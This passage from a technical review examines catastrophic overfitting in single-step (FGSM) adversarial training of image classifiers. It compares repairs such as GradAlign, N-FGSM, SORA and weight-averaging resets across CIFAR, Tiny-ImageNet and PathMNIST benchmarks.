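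FGSM training was 5.7 times as fast as seven-step PGD training. Each update takes two forward and two backward passes with FGSM and eight of each with PGD, so an FGSM epoch should be 4 times as fast. Epochs took about 24 seconds with FGSM and 103 seconds with PGD, which fits that prediction. The rest of the difference is due to the number of epochs, which was 30 for the FGSM network and 40 for the PGD network.

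PGD training also produced a network with 4.6 percentage points higher robust accuracy. The paper's summary calls FGSM training "as effective as" PGD training, which is true only when compared with the older PGD result of Mądry and colleagues, 45.80%. A fairer measure of speed is the time each method needs to reach the same robustness. FGSM reached 45% in 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, while PGD took 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes, which makes FGSM 2.8 times as fast.

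FGSM accounts for only a small part of the much larger speedup from 80 hours to 6 minutes. The 80 hours (4,966 minutes) are how long Mądry and colleagues' original code took on Wong and colleagues' hardware. That code trains a much wider network for 205 epochs, without the cyclic learning rate or mixed precision. Switching PGD training to the smaller network and the fast schedule cuts the time to 17.5 minutes, a factor of 284, and replacing PGD with FGSM cuts it by a further factor of 2.8. The robust accuracies also aren't directly comparable, because Mądry and colleagues measured theirs with a weaker attack, 20 steps of PGD without restarts.

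The ImageNet comparison has a similar flaw. At ε = 2/255, FGSM training took 12.1 hours and reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD, while free adversarial training took 52.2 hours and reached 43.3%. The free version ran without mixed precision, which would have cut its time to 38.8 hours. Unlike the FGSM run, it also didn't start on small images and move to larger ones. Wong and colleagues did not train an ImageNet network with PGD, so the experiment doesn't show how much robustness is lost by using FGSM instead.

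### What the collapse looks like during training

Wong and colleagues called the failure in their table catastrophic overfitting. During single-step adversarial training, accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to about zero, while accuracy against FGSM stays high. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this failure also appears on the training images, because the network has overfitted to the single-step attack.

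Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such run, in which they trained a ResNet-18 on plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. For the first 22 epochs or so, FGSM was nearly as good an attack as PGD, whose average loss was never more than 5% higher. Around epoch 23, these test-set figures changed within a single epoch:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
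| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the cosine similarity between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. After the collapse, the gradient at the clean image carried almost no information about the loss a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues found the same gradient masking in ImageNet networks, but here it appeared abruptly.

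During the collapse, the training loss falls and accuracy under the training attack doubles, so an engineer who logs only these two metrics would see the best epoch of the run. Clean accuracy also rises. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) evaluated a network every 100 batches and found that its clean accuracy went from 73% to 80% while its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. More frequent checkpoints showed that the main drop in PGD accuracy took just 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

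### Stopping before the collapse

The collapse is easy to detect with a PGD attack on a few images. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attack one batch of 128 training images with five steps of PGD. If accuracy on that batch suddenly drops, they stop training and keep the network from before the drop. The check computes 640 gradients, compared with about 50,000 for the FGSM attacks in one epoch, so it hardly affects the training time.

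The check has to use a strong enough attack, because a weak one can make the false improvement look real. In Pan's run, the network had 86% accuracy against three steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255, but ten steps defeated it. Starting from the clean image, three such steps can change a value by at most 6/255, so they cannot reach the edge of the 8/255 budget.

Early stopping rescued both failed settings in the main table, but only partly:

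| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 min |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 min |

The networks rescued by early stopping have about 6 to 7 points less robust accuracy and 13 points less clean accuracy than the best random-start network. The learning rate schedule probably explains much of the loss. Judging by the training time, the zero-start run stopped after about 19 of its 30 epochs, when the learning rate was still well over half its peak, so it missed the later epochs in which networks usually gain much of their accuracy as the rate comes down. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise found that early stopping often greatly reduced clean accuracy. Early stopping is a good safeguard against releasing a network with no robustness, but a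 training method that doesn't collapse is much better.

### Varied perturbations

Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. Plain FGSM changes pixel values by the full ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes and learns to resist only the largest ones. Starting FGSM from a random perturbation adds smaller changes to the training.

This fits both failures in the table. With α = 16/255, twice ε, the step carries every value to the limit from any starting point, so the random start leaves no intermediate values. Wong and colleagues also found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network had more values between zero and the limit than those against a robust network, perhaps because training had missed those sizes.

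Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the explanation by removing intermediate values from the perturbations used in PGD training. They ran ten steps of PGD as usual and then set every value of the final perturbation to +ε or −ε. If intermediate values were essential, this training should have failed, but it reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. This difference is well within the variation between runs.

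A network can therefore become robust while training only at the extremes, if the attack picks the right signs. The experiment shows that a lack of variety isn't enough to cause a collapse, though variety may still help when the signs come from a single gradient.

### Shorter perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that the random start works because it makes the perturbation shorter. The main error in FGSM's linear approximation grows with the square of the perturbation's Euclidean length. Two perturbations with the same largest change, ε, can differ in length if one changes many values by less than ε.

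The average shortening follows from a short calculation. Take one input value whose gradient is positive, and treat the sign of the gradient as independent of where that value started. The starting change η is equally likely to be anywhere from −ε to ε. Before clipping, the change u = η + α is therefore equally likely to be anywhere from α − ε to α + ε. Clipping leaves u alone up to ε and replaces anything larger with ε, which happens over a stretch of length α. The mean squared change is then

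mean of δ² = [(ε³ − (α − ε)³)/3 + αε²] / (2ε)

The first term in the square brackets is the integral of u² over the unclipped stretch, and the second is the clipped part. Multiplying out gives

mean of δ² = α²/2 + ε²/3 − α³/(6ε)

A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry. For plain FGSM from a zero start, δ² is always ε². The table sets these values beside Wong and colleagues' results at ε = 8/255. The third column is the square root of the mean, which is the step size at which plain FGSM would produce perturbations of the same length:

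| Start and step size | Mean squared change | Equivalent plain FGSM step | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, α = ε | ε² | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |
| Random, α = ε | 0.67ε² | 6.5/255 | 44.01% |
| Random, α = 1.25ε | 0.79ε² | 7.1/255 | 46.06% |
| Random, α = 2ε | ε² | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |

Only the two settings with full-length perturbations collapse. The random start also weakens the attack. If the loss were exactly linear, FGSM with a random start and α = ε would raise it on average by only three quarters as much as plain FGSM. Training with this attack still produces a far better network than training with plain FGSM.

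If this explanation is right, plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step should work without any randomness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a zero start and α = 7/255, and tested at ε = 8/255. With early stopping in all cases, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, nearly the same as the 45.60% with a random start and well above the 36.35% for plain FGSM with α = 8/255.

However, the random start must help prevent collapse in some way besides shortening the perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that random-start training with α = 1.25ε still works at ε = 9/255. By their formula, those perturbations are as long as plain FGSM's at ε = 8/255, where training collapses.

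Two later experiments give stronger evidence against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's claim about length. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, draw the starting noise from a range twice as wide as ε and leave out the clipping. The mean squared change rises to about 2.3ε², but training doesn't collapse. It does collapse when they lengthen the FGSM step without adding noise. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, add noise to the image and then take a full FGSM step, which also prevents collapse. They conclude that noise helps by keeping the loss closer to linear around each image. This still supports Andriushchenko and Flammarion's broader view that FGSM training fails when the loss stops being locally linear.

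### How a network loses its linearity

The loss is fairly linear around each image when FGSM training begins, so the nonlinearity must develop during training. A ResNet-18 with random weights has a gradient alignment of 0.85, which means that one gradient predicts the loss fairly well throughout the permitted region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also prove that a network with a single convolutional layer has an alignment of at least 0.5 before training when the network is wide enough and the image has enough patches.

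To see how, they trained a tiny network with one layer of four filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. It collapsed in the same way as the ResNet, after about six epochs at ε = 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector of a kind known to amplify fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other three. A small random change to the image could switch many of this filter's ReLU units on or off, which changed the gradient. When they set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

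Collapse therefore doesn't require a deep network or many weights. In the ResNet, though, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters that caused it, so removing such filters isn't a general remedy.

### GradAlign and its cost

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever nearby gradients disagree:

Ω = average of [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))]

training loss = L(x + δ, y) + λΩ

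Here δ is the plain FGSM perturbation, η is a random point within the budget, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ω is 0 when the two gradients always point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. It depends only on their directions, so making the gradients smaller doesn't by itself reduce the penalty.

The penalty is a function of input gradients, so training has to differentiate those gradients again with respect to the network's weights. This makes training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone. The penalty's coefficient λ also needs tuning. The CIFAR-10 experiments used λ = 0.2 at ε = 8/255 and λ = 2 at ε = 16/255. At ε = 16/255, any λ from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy, but some runs collapsed when λ was too small.

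They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, averaging over five runs. The networks trained and faced attack at the same ε:

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

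The random start only raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. At ε = 16/255, early stopping recovers some of the lost accuracy. Random-start training then reaches 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training under the same stopping rule. Even two-step PGD training collapsed in some runs at this ε, which is why its average accuracy of 9.92% has a standard deviation of 14 points.

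GradAlign prevented collapse in every setting shown, even at ε = 32/255, where the perturbations are so large that clean accuracy falls to 23%. At ε = 8/255, however, it is hard to justify. Two-step PGD training was slightly more robust and needs only about one and a half times as many passes as FGSM training, while GradAlign triples the running time. GradAlign also saves little time compared with longer PGD training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) timed it at 5,612 seconds, one fifth less than the 7,027 seconds for PGD training with weight averaging.

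The limit on ε also depends on the dataset, and results near that limit can be unpredictable. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training without a random start worked at 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, it still reached 20.6% accuracy under PGD, while the version with a random start collapsed to 0.1%. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse at the same ε, with 0.08% without a random start and 16.49% with one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs because of the computation involved, so which version failed may have been due to chance.

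### Recovering from a collapse

In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) questioned whether successful runs avoid collapse. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with the random start and Wong and colleagues' recommended schedule, and compared a run that stayed robust with one that collapsed at about epoch 26. The successful run looked smooth when measured once per epoch, but measurements every 10 batches showed that it also had a sudden drop in robust accuracy, then recovered within a few batches.

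On this view, the random start matters because it sometimes lets the attack find a useful gradient after the gradient at the clean image has become misleading. Once FGSM finds damaging perturbations again, training restores the network's robustness. The random start doesn't always succeed, so a long enough run should eventually fail. Li and colleagues ran the method 25 times on a 100-epoch schedule, and every run collapsed before epoch 70.

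To test whether recovery alone was enough, they then trained with plain FGSM from a zero start, monitored accuracy under PGD, and switched to PGD training for a few batches after each sudden drop. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time, and it remained robust over the long schedule. Adding the random start back made the collapses much rarer.

Their practical version checks one validation batch every 20 batches. If robust accuracy has fallen by more than 10 percentage points, it trains on ten-step PGD until the next check. With the longer schedule, this version reached 48.43% accuracy under PGD after 28 minutes of training. The original random-start method reached 46.14% in 12 minutes, and full PGD training reached 51.74% in 166 minutes. A network taken from just after a recovery still had 38.68% accuracy under FAB, an attack not used in its training, so its robustness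 was not limited to PGD.

These experiments show that a run can recover from a collapse and can succeed despite several, but they don't explain why the step size matters so much. Training with a step of 16/255 computes the gradient at the same kind of random point as training with a step of 10/255, so it should be just as good at finding a useful direction after a collapse, but it never recovers. Local linearity better explains what starts the collapse, while recovery helps explain why some runs still succeed.

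Researchers still disagree about the cause. Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely affects the training loss. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that controls a network's answer.

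## Repairs to single-step training compared in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways to stop FGSM training from collapsing, usually testing each with its own network and training schedule. In 2026, two large studies compared many of these repairs side by side. On the usual datasets of small photographs, the best repairs took roughly 40% as long as PGD training and came within about half a percentage point of its robustness. However, several methods that were stable on photographs collapsed on a dataset of medical images.

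### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to separate the effect of a training method from everything around it. On public leaderboards, a high rank may come from a larger network, a longer schedule or hundreds of millions of generated training images. They therefore rewrote 21 methods, including PGD training, in one codebase and gave them the same conditions:

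- a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and the similar PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet (photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes);
- 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning rate schedule and data augmentation;
- no training images from outside the dataset;
- three runs per method.

They attacked the trained networks with 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD, with AutoAttack, and with CR Attack, a newer method whose results nearly always matched AutoAttack's. Training and testing both used ε = 8/255, according to Pan.

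Two of the shared conditions, weight averaging and a form of early stopping, make collapses harder to see. The running average of the weights changes more slowly than the weights themselves. For early stopping, Pan and Yao kept the network from each run that had the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. Plain FGSM training with a zero start therefore ends with 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 instead of zero. In the benchmark's published training curves, Pan later found 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the weights collapsed. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of these runs and never collapsed in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine of the collapsed runs that Pan could check.

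| Training method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 69.17% | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| N-AAER | 77.67% | 47.38% | 22.74% | 8.74% | 31 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
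| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

NuAT penalises the attack's changes to the network's class scores across a whole batch, and LIET removes label information during training. The Tiny-ImageNet figure for N-AAER comes from Pan's later paper and has a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so at least one run must have lost nearly all its robustness.

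Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which PGD result they are compared with. N-FGSM beats plain PGD training by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, but the plain PGD result apparently lacks the weight averaging that the single-step methods received. With averaging, PGD training gains 6 points and stays ahead of every single-step method on both CIFAR datasets. LIET's lead of 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet is within the variation between runs.

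The savings in time are real. On Tiny-ImageNet, PGD training took 7.9 hours, LIET 3.2 hours and N-FGSM 2.3 hours.

The results also depend on the attack used for testing. Under 50 steps of PGD, LIET is 1.8 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than PGD training with averaged weights, but under AutoAttack it is half a point less accurate. The accuracy of SSAT, another single-step method, drops from 51.46% to 38.33% between the same two tests. Pan also led the development of LIET, so an independent comparison of the leading methods would be useful.

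### Wider noise and remembered perturbations

N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues, makes the smallest change to FGSM with a random start:

1. Draw a starting change for every input value, uniformly between −2ε and 2ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the noisy image.
3. Take one signed step of size ε.
4. Clip the result to the valid pixel range, but not to within ε of the original image.

With ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel value of 100 might start at 112 and end at 120, a change of 20. A value can change by up to 24, so the network trains on larger perturbations than it will face in testing. This lowers clean accuracy somewhat. *SORA*, the other large comparison from 2026, reports that a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with N-FGSM instead of the random start had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (43.95% versus 42.48%) but lower clean accuracy (79.05% versus 82.61%).

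FGSM-PGI replaces the noise with a better-informed start. As *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* describes it, the method stores the perturbation for each training image and starts from it in the next epoch. Each epoch still takes one attack step per image, but the perturbation can improve over many epochs, much as it would over the steps of an iterative attack. The difference is that the weights change between steps. A related version, FGSM-MEP, builds the start from a running average of earlier perturbations. It also adds a penalty to the training loss:

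β · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + δ₀)‖²

Here f gives the network's class scores, δ₀ is the starting perturbation, δ is the final one, and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large when the scores change a lot between the two perturbed inputs.

Storing one perturbation for each of 98,000 Tiny-ImageNet images takes 4.8 GB of memory, at four bytes per pixel value. In the benchmark, FGSM-PGI used 14 GB more than N-FGSM, enough for about three sets of perturbations. One set for the full ImageNet training data, at 224 by 224 pixels, would take about 770 GB.

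### Steps that overshoot

Other repairs deal with steps that overshoot and lower the loss instead of raising it. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples and links them closely to the onset of collapse. For example, an image is abnormal if the loss is 0.5 after noise is added and 0.3 after the step. Training on it does not correct the weakness that the attack missed.

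Lin and colleagues' method, AAER, leaves the FGSM step alone and adds a penalty when a batch contains such examples:

penalty = λ₁ · (n/m) · [λ₂ · D + λ₃ · max(A − N, 0)]

In a batch of m images, n are abnormal, and D is the average drop in their loss. A and N are the average squared changes in class scores for abnormal and normal examples. Suppose 10 of 128 images are abnormal, D is 0.2, and A exceeds N by 1. With the recommended weights of 1, 1.5 and 0.15, the penalty is 1 × (10/128) × (1.5 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1), or about 0.035.

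The version in the benchmark, N-AAER, adds this penalty to N-FGSM. If a batch has no abnormal examples, the penalty is zero and the two methods are identical. That probably explains why they have exactly the same accuracies on one of *SORA*'s medical datasets. N-AAER was no better than N-FGSM on any of the benchmark's three datasets.

Shortening the step is a more direct remedy. ATAS gives each training image its own step size:

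α = γ / (c + √v)

where v is a running average of the squared length of that image's gradient. With the recommended γ = 2cε and c = 0.01, an image with almost no gradient gets a step of 2ε. If √v is 0.01, the step is ε, and if √v is 0.03, it is ε/2. Images with steep gradients therefore get gentler attacks. SSAT, which *SORA* calls FGSM-CKPT, tries several fractions of the full step and trains on the one that leaves the network least accurate, which takes extra forward passes.

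ATAS and SSAT give up too much robustness. In *SORA*'s tests on CIFAR-10, ATAS had 87.25% clean accuracy but only 37.25% under AutoAttack, nearly 7 percentage points less than N-FGSM. SSAT had a similar pattern in the benchmark.

### A step size from second-order information

SORA, the method that gives *SORA* its title, estimates where the loss peaks. Let g be the gradient at the noisy image and p its sign. A step of size α along p changes the loss by about

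α‖g‖₁ + (α²/2) · pᵀHp

The first term is FGSM's linear approximation. The Hessian H contains the loss's second derivatives, so pᵀHp measures curvature along the step. When this curvature is negative, the estimated loss peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁ / (pᵀHp).

Computing H would take far too long, but a second gradient gives the same information. If g′ is the gradient after a step of size α, the slope along p has changed from ‖g‖₁ to p·g′. Substituting that change for the curvature gives

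α* = α / (1 − r), where r = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

If the loss rises by d − d²/8, its slope is 1 at the start and 0.5 at d = 2. Then r is 0.5 and α* is 2/0.5 = 4, which is where the loss peaks.

Training already computes nearly all of g′ when it updates the weights, and getting the rest only requires carrying backpropagation one layer further, to the input. But g′ is available too late to set the step for the current batch, so SORA uses a running average of r from earlier batches. It replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, and caps the result at 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the step is below the cap only when r is less than about 0.68. SORA then draws a separate step for each input value, uniformly between 0 and α*, and adds it to a random start within ε. Like N-FGSM, it doesn't clip the total change to ε.

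The random steps address a problem that *SORA* calls epsilon overfitting. One collapsed CIFAR-10 network was 91.33% accurate under FGSM at ε = 5/255 but only 38.17% at 3/255. The smaller step did more damage because the network had learned to resist perturbations of certain sizes. This revives Wong and colleagues' idea that training perturbations need to vary.

On CIFAR-10, SORA's adaptive step size stayed at the cap for nearly all of training, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.83%, almost the same as N-FGSM's. On PathMNIST, a dataset of microscope images of colorectal tissue, the step size changed constantly, and removing the adaptive step cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

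The cosine similarity between g and g′ also provides an early warning. In one plain FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. Computing it takes almost no extra work, so it could replace the repeated PGD tests that Li and colleagues used to trigger recovery.

### A stricter training loss

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* keeps the existing attack and changes what the network learns from it. Write z and z′ for the class scores of the clean and attacked images, and q for the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the scores. The new loss is

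L(x, y) + q·(z′ − z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

The sum of the three terms is never smaller than the ordinary loss on the attacked image, because cross-entropy is convex in the class scores, its curvature never exceeds ½, and the sum is a second-order expansion that uses ½ as the curvature. For example, suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and the attack changes the scores from (2, 0) to (1, 1). The three terms are 0.127, 0.238 and 0.5, which add up to 0.865, while the actual loss on the attacked image is 0.693.

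The extra strictness discourages large score changes even where the single-step attack has not found an error. It could be too much late in training, so a second version gradually returns to the ordinary loss. The paper reports that adding this loss to existing fast methods improves robustness, and attributes the gain to a smoother loss around each image. The FastAT Benchmark does not include this method.

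These are the main costs and settings compared with FGSM training from a random start:

| Repair | Extra cost | Settings to choose, with recommended values |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | None | Noise range (2ε) and step size (ε) |
| FGSM-PGI | About 40% more time, and memory for stored perturbations | Step size and weight of the penalty |
| ATAS | Memory that grows with the training set | Averaging factor (0.5), c (0.01) and γ (2cε) |
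| N-AAER | Almost none | Three weights (1, 1.5 and 0.15), as well as N-FGSM's settings |
| SORA | Almost none | Numerator (0.02), averaging factor (0.05) and cap (2ε) |
| Quadratic upper bound | One more forward pass, for the clean image | None in the basic version |

### Where training still collapses

*SORA* tested its baselines mostly with the settings their developers recommend, on six datasets and several kinds of network. These are accuracies under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs:

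| Training method | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 43.63% | 20.67% | 0.77% |
| ATAS | 39.52% | 17.17% | 0.94% |
| N-FGSM | 45.26% | 21.75% | 1.90% |
| N-AAER | 45.27% | 21.72% | 1.89% |
| SORA | 44.96% | 21.56% | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 42.69% | 20.72% | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 47.17% | 22.88% | 50.70% |

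The random start alone isn't a dependable repair at 8/255. It worked for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but failed when either the network or the dataset changed. N-FGSM and N-AAER still worked after either change but failed on PathMNIST. SORA was the only repair in the table that stayed robust in all three settings.

The results in *SORA* don't support its claim that its method performs best across all settings. On Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet-28, SORA had 14.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM. Some other entries should also be treated with caution. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the paper gives N-AAER a higher accuracy under AutoAttack (43.96%) than on clean images (33.03%), which can't be true of the same networks.

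N-FGSM stayed robust at larger ε on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 37.54% when training and testing both used ε = 12/255, and 29.23% at 16/255. SORA scored 37.32% and 27.12%. ATAS fell to 12.08% at 12/255, and its results varied widely between runs. MultiGrad, which changes a value only if the gradients from three random starts agree on its sign, still worked at 12/255 but had 0.00% accuracy at 16/255.

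*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* also tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The random start, FGSM-MEP and GradAlign each collapsed in all three runs. The GradAlign result contradicts Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who found it stable at this ε. The disagreement may come from the settings, since the network and schedule were different and GradAlign's penalty needs tuning.

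Vision transformers seem less prone to collapse, at least on photographs. In *SORA*'s tests, plain FGSM training gave a small transformer 21.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, close to the 22.21% from two-step PGD training. However, its clean accuracy was only 38.04%, and the same method collapsed on PathMNIST.

### Collapse as a hidden trigger

The same backdoor paper offers a new explanation for these failures. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data so that a network gives a chosen answer whenever it sees the pattern. "Unlearnable" data works similarly. Each image carries a perturbation that indicates its correct label, and the network learns the perturbation instead of what the image shows. The paper argues that FGSM perturbations contain a weak version of such a trigger, which a collapsed network uses to recognise the true class.

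To test this, the researchers tracked the average perturbation for each class during training and added a penalty that pushed individual perturbations away from their class average. At ε = 16/255, the penalty prevented collapse and raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 14.76% with the random start, and from near zero to 22.19% with FGSM-MEP.

They also borrowed a treatment for networks with backdoors, training a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch. This restored stable training, but collapse tended to return. Collapsed networks had some weights far from the typical size in their layer, and penalizing these outliers had a longer-lasting effect. It kept all three random-start runs stable, with a final accuracy of 15.70% under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on large weights failed, and clipping the outliers did not reliably prevent another collapse.

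This explanation is close to label leaking. It conflicts with the linear-approximation account, in which FGSM fails because the gradient at one point no longer predicts the loss a short distance away. That account doesn't require perturbations to contain any information about the class.

The paper's measurements are hard to reconcile with the trigger explanation. Before collapse, perturbations for different classes formed separate groups, but afterwards they overlapped completely. If the network were identifying the class from the perturbation, the groups should be separate after collapse. The researchers reply that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation. The linear account explains the overlap more simply, since gradients that change erratically around an image would scatter the perturbations. The penalty that prevented collapse may also have worked by making perturbations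 more varied, whether or not they contained a trigger.

The weight outliers fit either explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already found that one filter with overgrown weights caused the collapse of their tiny network, and that removing the filter restored much of the gradient alignment.

### Collapse as weight drift

Pan, who offers a different explanation, retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. The weights lost most of their robustness, but the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

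Pan then moved gradually from the average to the current weights, recomputing the training attack at each point. For pairs saved after the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness over this path. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the current weights. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training has almost no tendency to bring them back.

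Tramèr and colleagues had argued that single-step training favors networks that weaken the attack, because weakening it lowers the training loss. If Pan is right, this lowers the loss by almost nothing, and the network reaches the collapsed state mostly by chance.

However, the loss may look flatter than it otherwise would because Pan's training recipe uses label smoothing, which trains the network to give the true class a probability well below 1. With the benchmark's smoothing factor of 0.4 and ten classes, the average loss under the usual formula can't fall below about 1.44, while pure guessing gives 2.30. If Pan measured the loss with smoothing, a change of 7.5% could cover about a sixth of the range between those values. The theory also assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, but Pan says this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method used in these measurements.

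The experiments support part of the linear account. Over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.79 to 0.32, so a single gradient was becoming less reliable for choosing perturbations before the network visibly failed. Weight drift could be how the network reaches the state in which the linear approximation is no longer accurate.

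Pan's results are harder to explain by a small set of faulty weights. Restoring the most altered fifth of the network's weight tensors to their earlier values raised accuracy under PGD from 4.3% to 13.3%, well short of the 40.9% it had before the collapse. The damage seems to be spread across much of the network.

The drift explanation leads to a simple repair. At the end of each epoch, Pan measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, Pan replaces the weights with their running average. This works only if the averaged weights are robust, so Pan adds two penalties that keep the class scores of clean and attacked images close together. Training with these penalties collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset was 50.45%. Plain FGSM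 training with the same reset reached only 38.34% because its averaged weights drifted too.

### Whether the repairs remove the need for tuning

Pan's method is sensitive to its threshold of 8 points. In one run with that threshold, the network recovered and finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. Raising the threshold to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, and the network finished with 7.94%. The penalties also need adjusting. Pan gives one penalty a weight of 4.0 on CIFAR-10, but the same weight reduced accuracy to 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan's final weights for those two datasets were 1.25 and 1.0, respectively.

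NuAT has the same problem. Its poor result on CIFAR-100 in the benchmark may be due to the weight of its penalty rather than a basic flaw in the method. When *SORA* reduced that weight from 4 to 1, NuAT scored 22.13% on a PreActResNet-18, slightly more than N-FGSM or SORA. On CIFAR-10, NuAT was the best single-step method in the FastAT Benchmark, but it averaged only 18.60% in *SORA*'s tests of a ResNet-18, and its results varied widely between runs. A setting that works for one network and dataset may still fail under another training schedule.

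Tuning can also improve N-FGSM on PathMNIST. Halving its step size from ε to ε/2 raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 18.84% to 37.08%, but the same change lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. GradAlign did badly on PathMNIST at all five penalty weights that *SORA* tested, with at most 8.65% accuracy.

SORA comes closest to removing the need for tuning because it used the same settings for every dataset. But its developers chose two of those settings on PathMNIST, where it has the largest advantage. Raising the numerator of its step-size formula from 0.02 to 0.05, with the other settings fixed, cut accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 19.90%. The same change made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, so tuning on an easy dataset would not have revealed this drop.

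The repairs have therefore mostly replaced tuning FGSM's step size with tuning noise ranges, penalty weights and thresholds. Published settings usually work on familiar photograph datasets, which is an improvement over FGSM with a random start. On new data, a developer still has to search for settings and check the results with a strong attack. A search that needs six full N-FGSM runs takes more computation than one run of ten-step PGD training.

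### The remaining gap to PGD training

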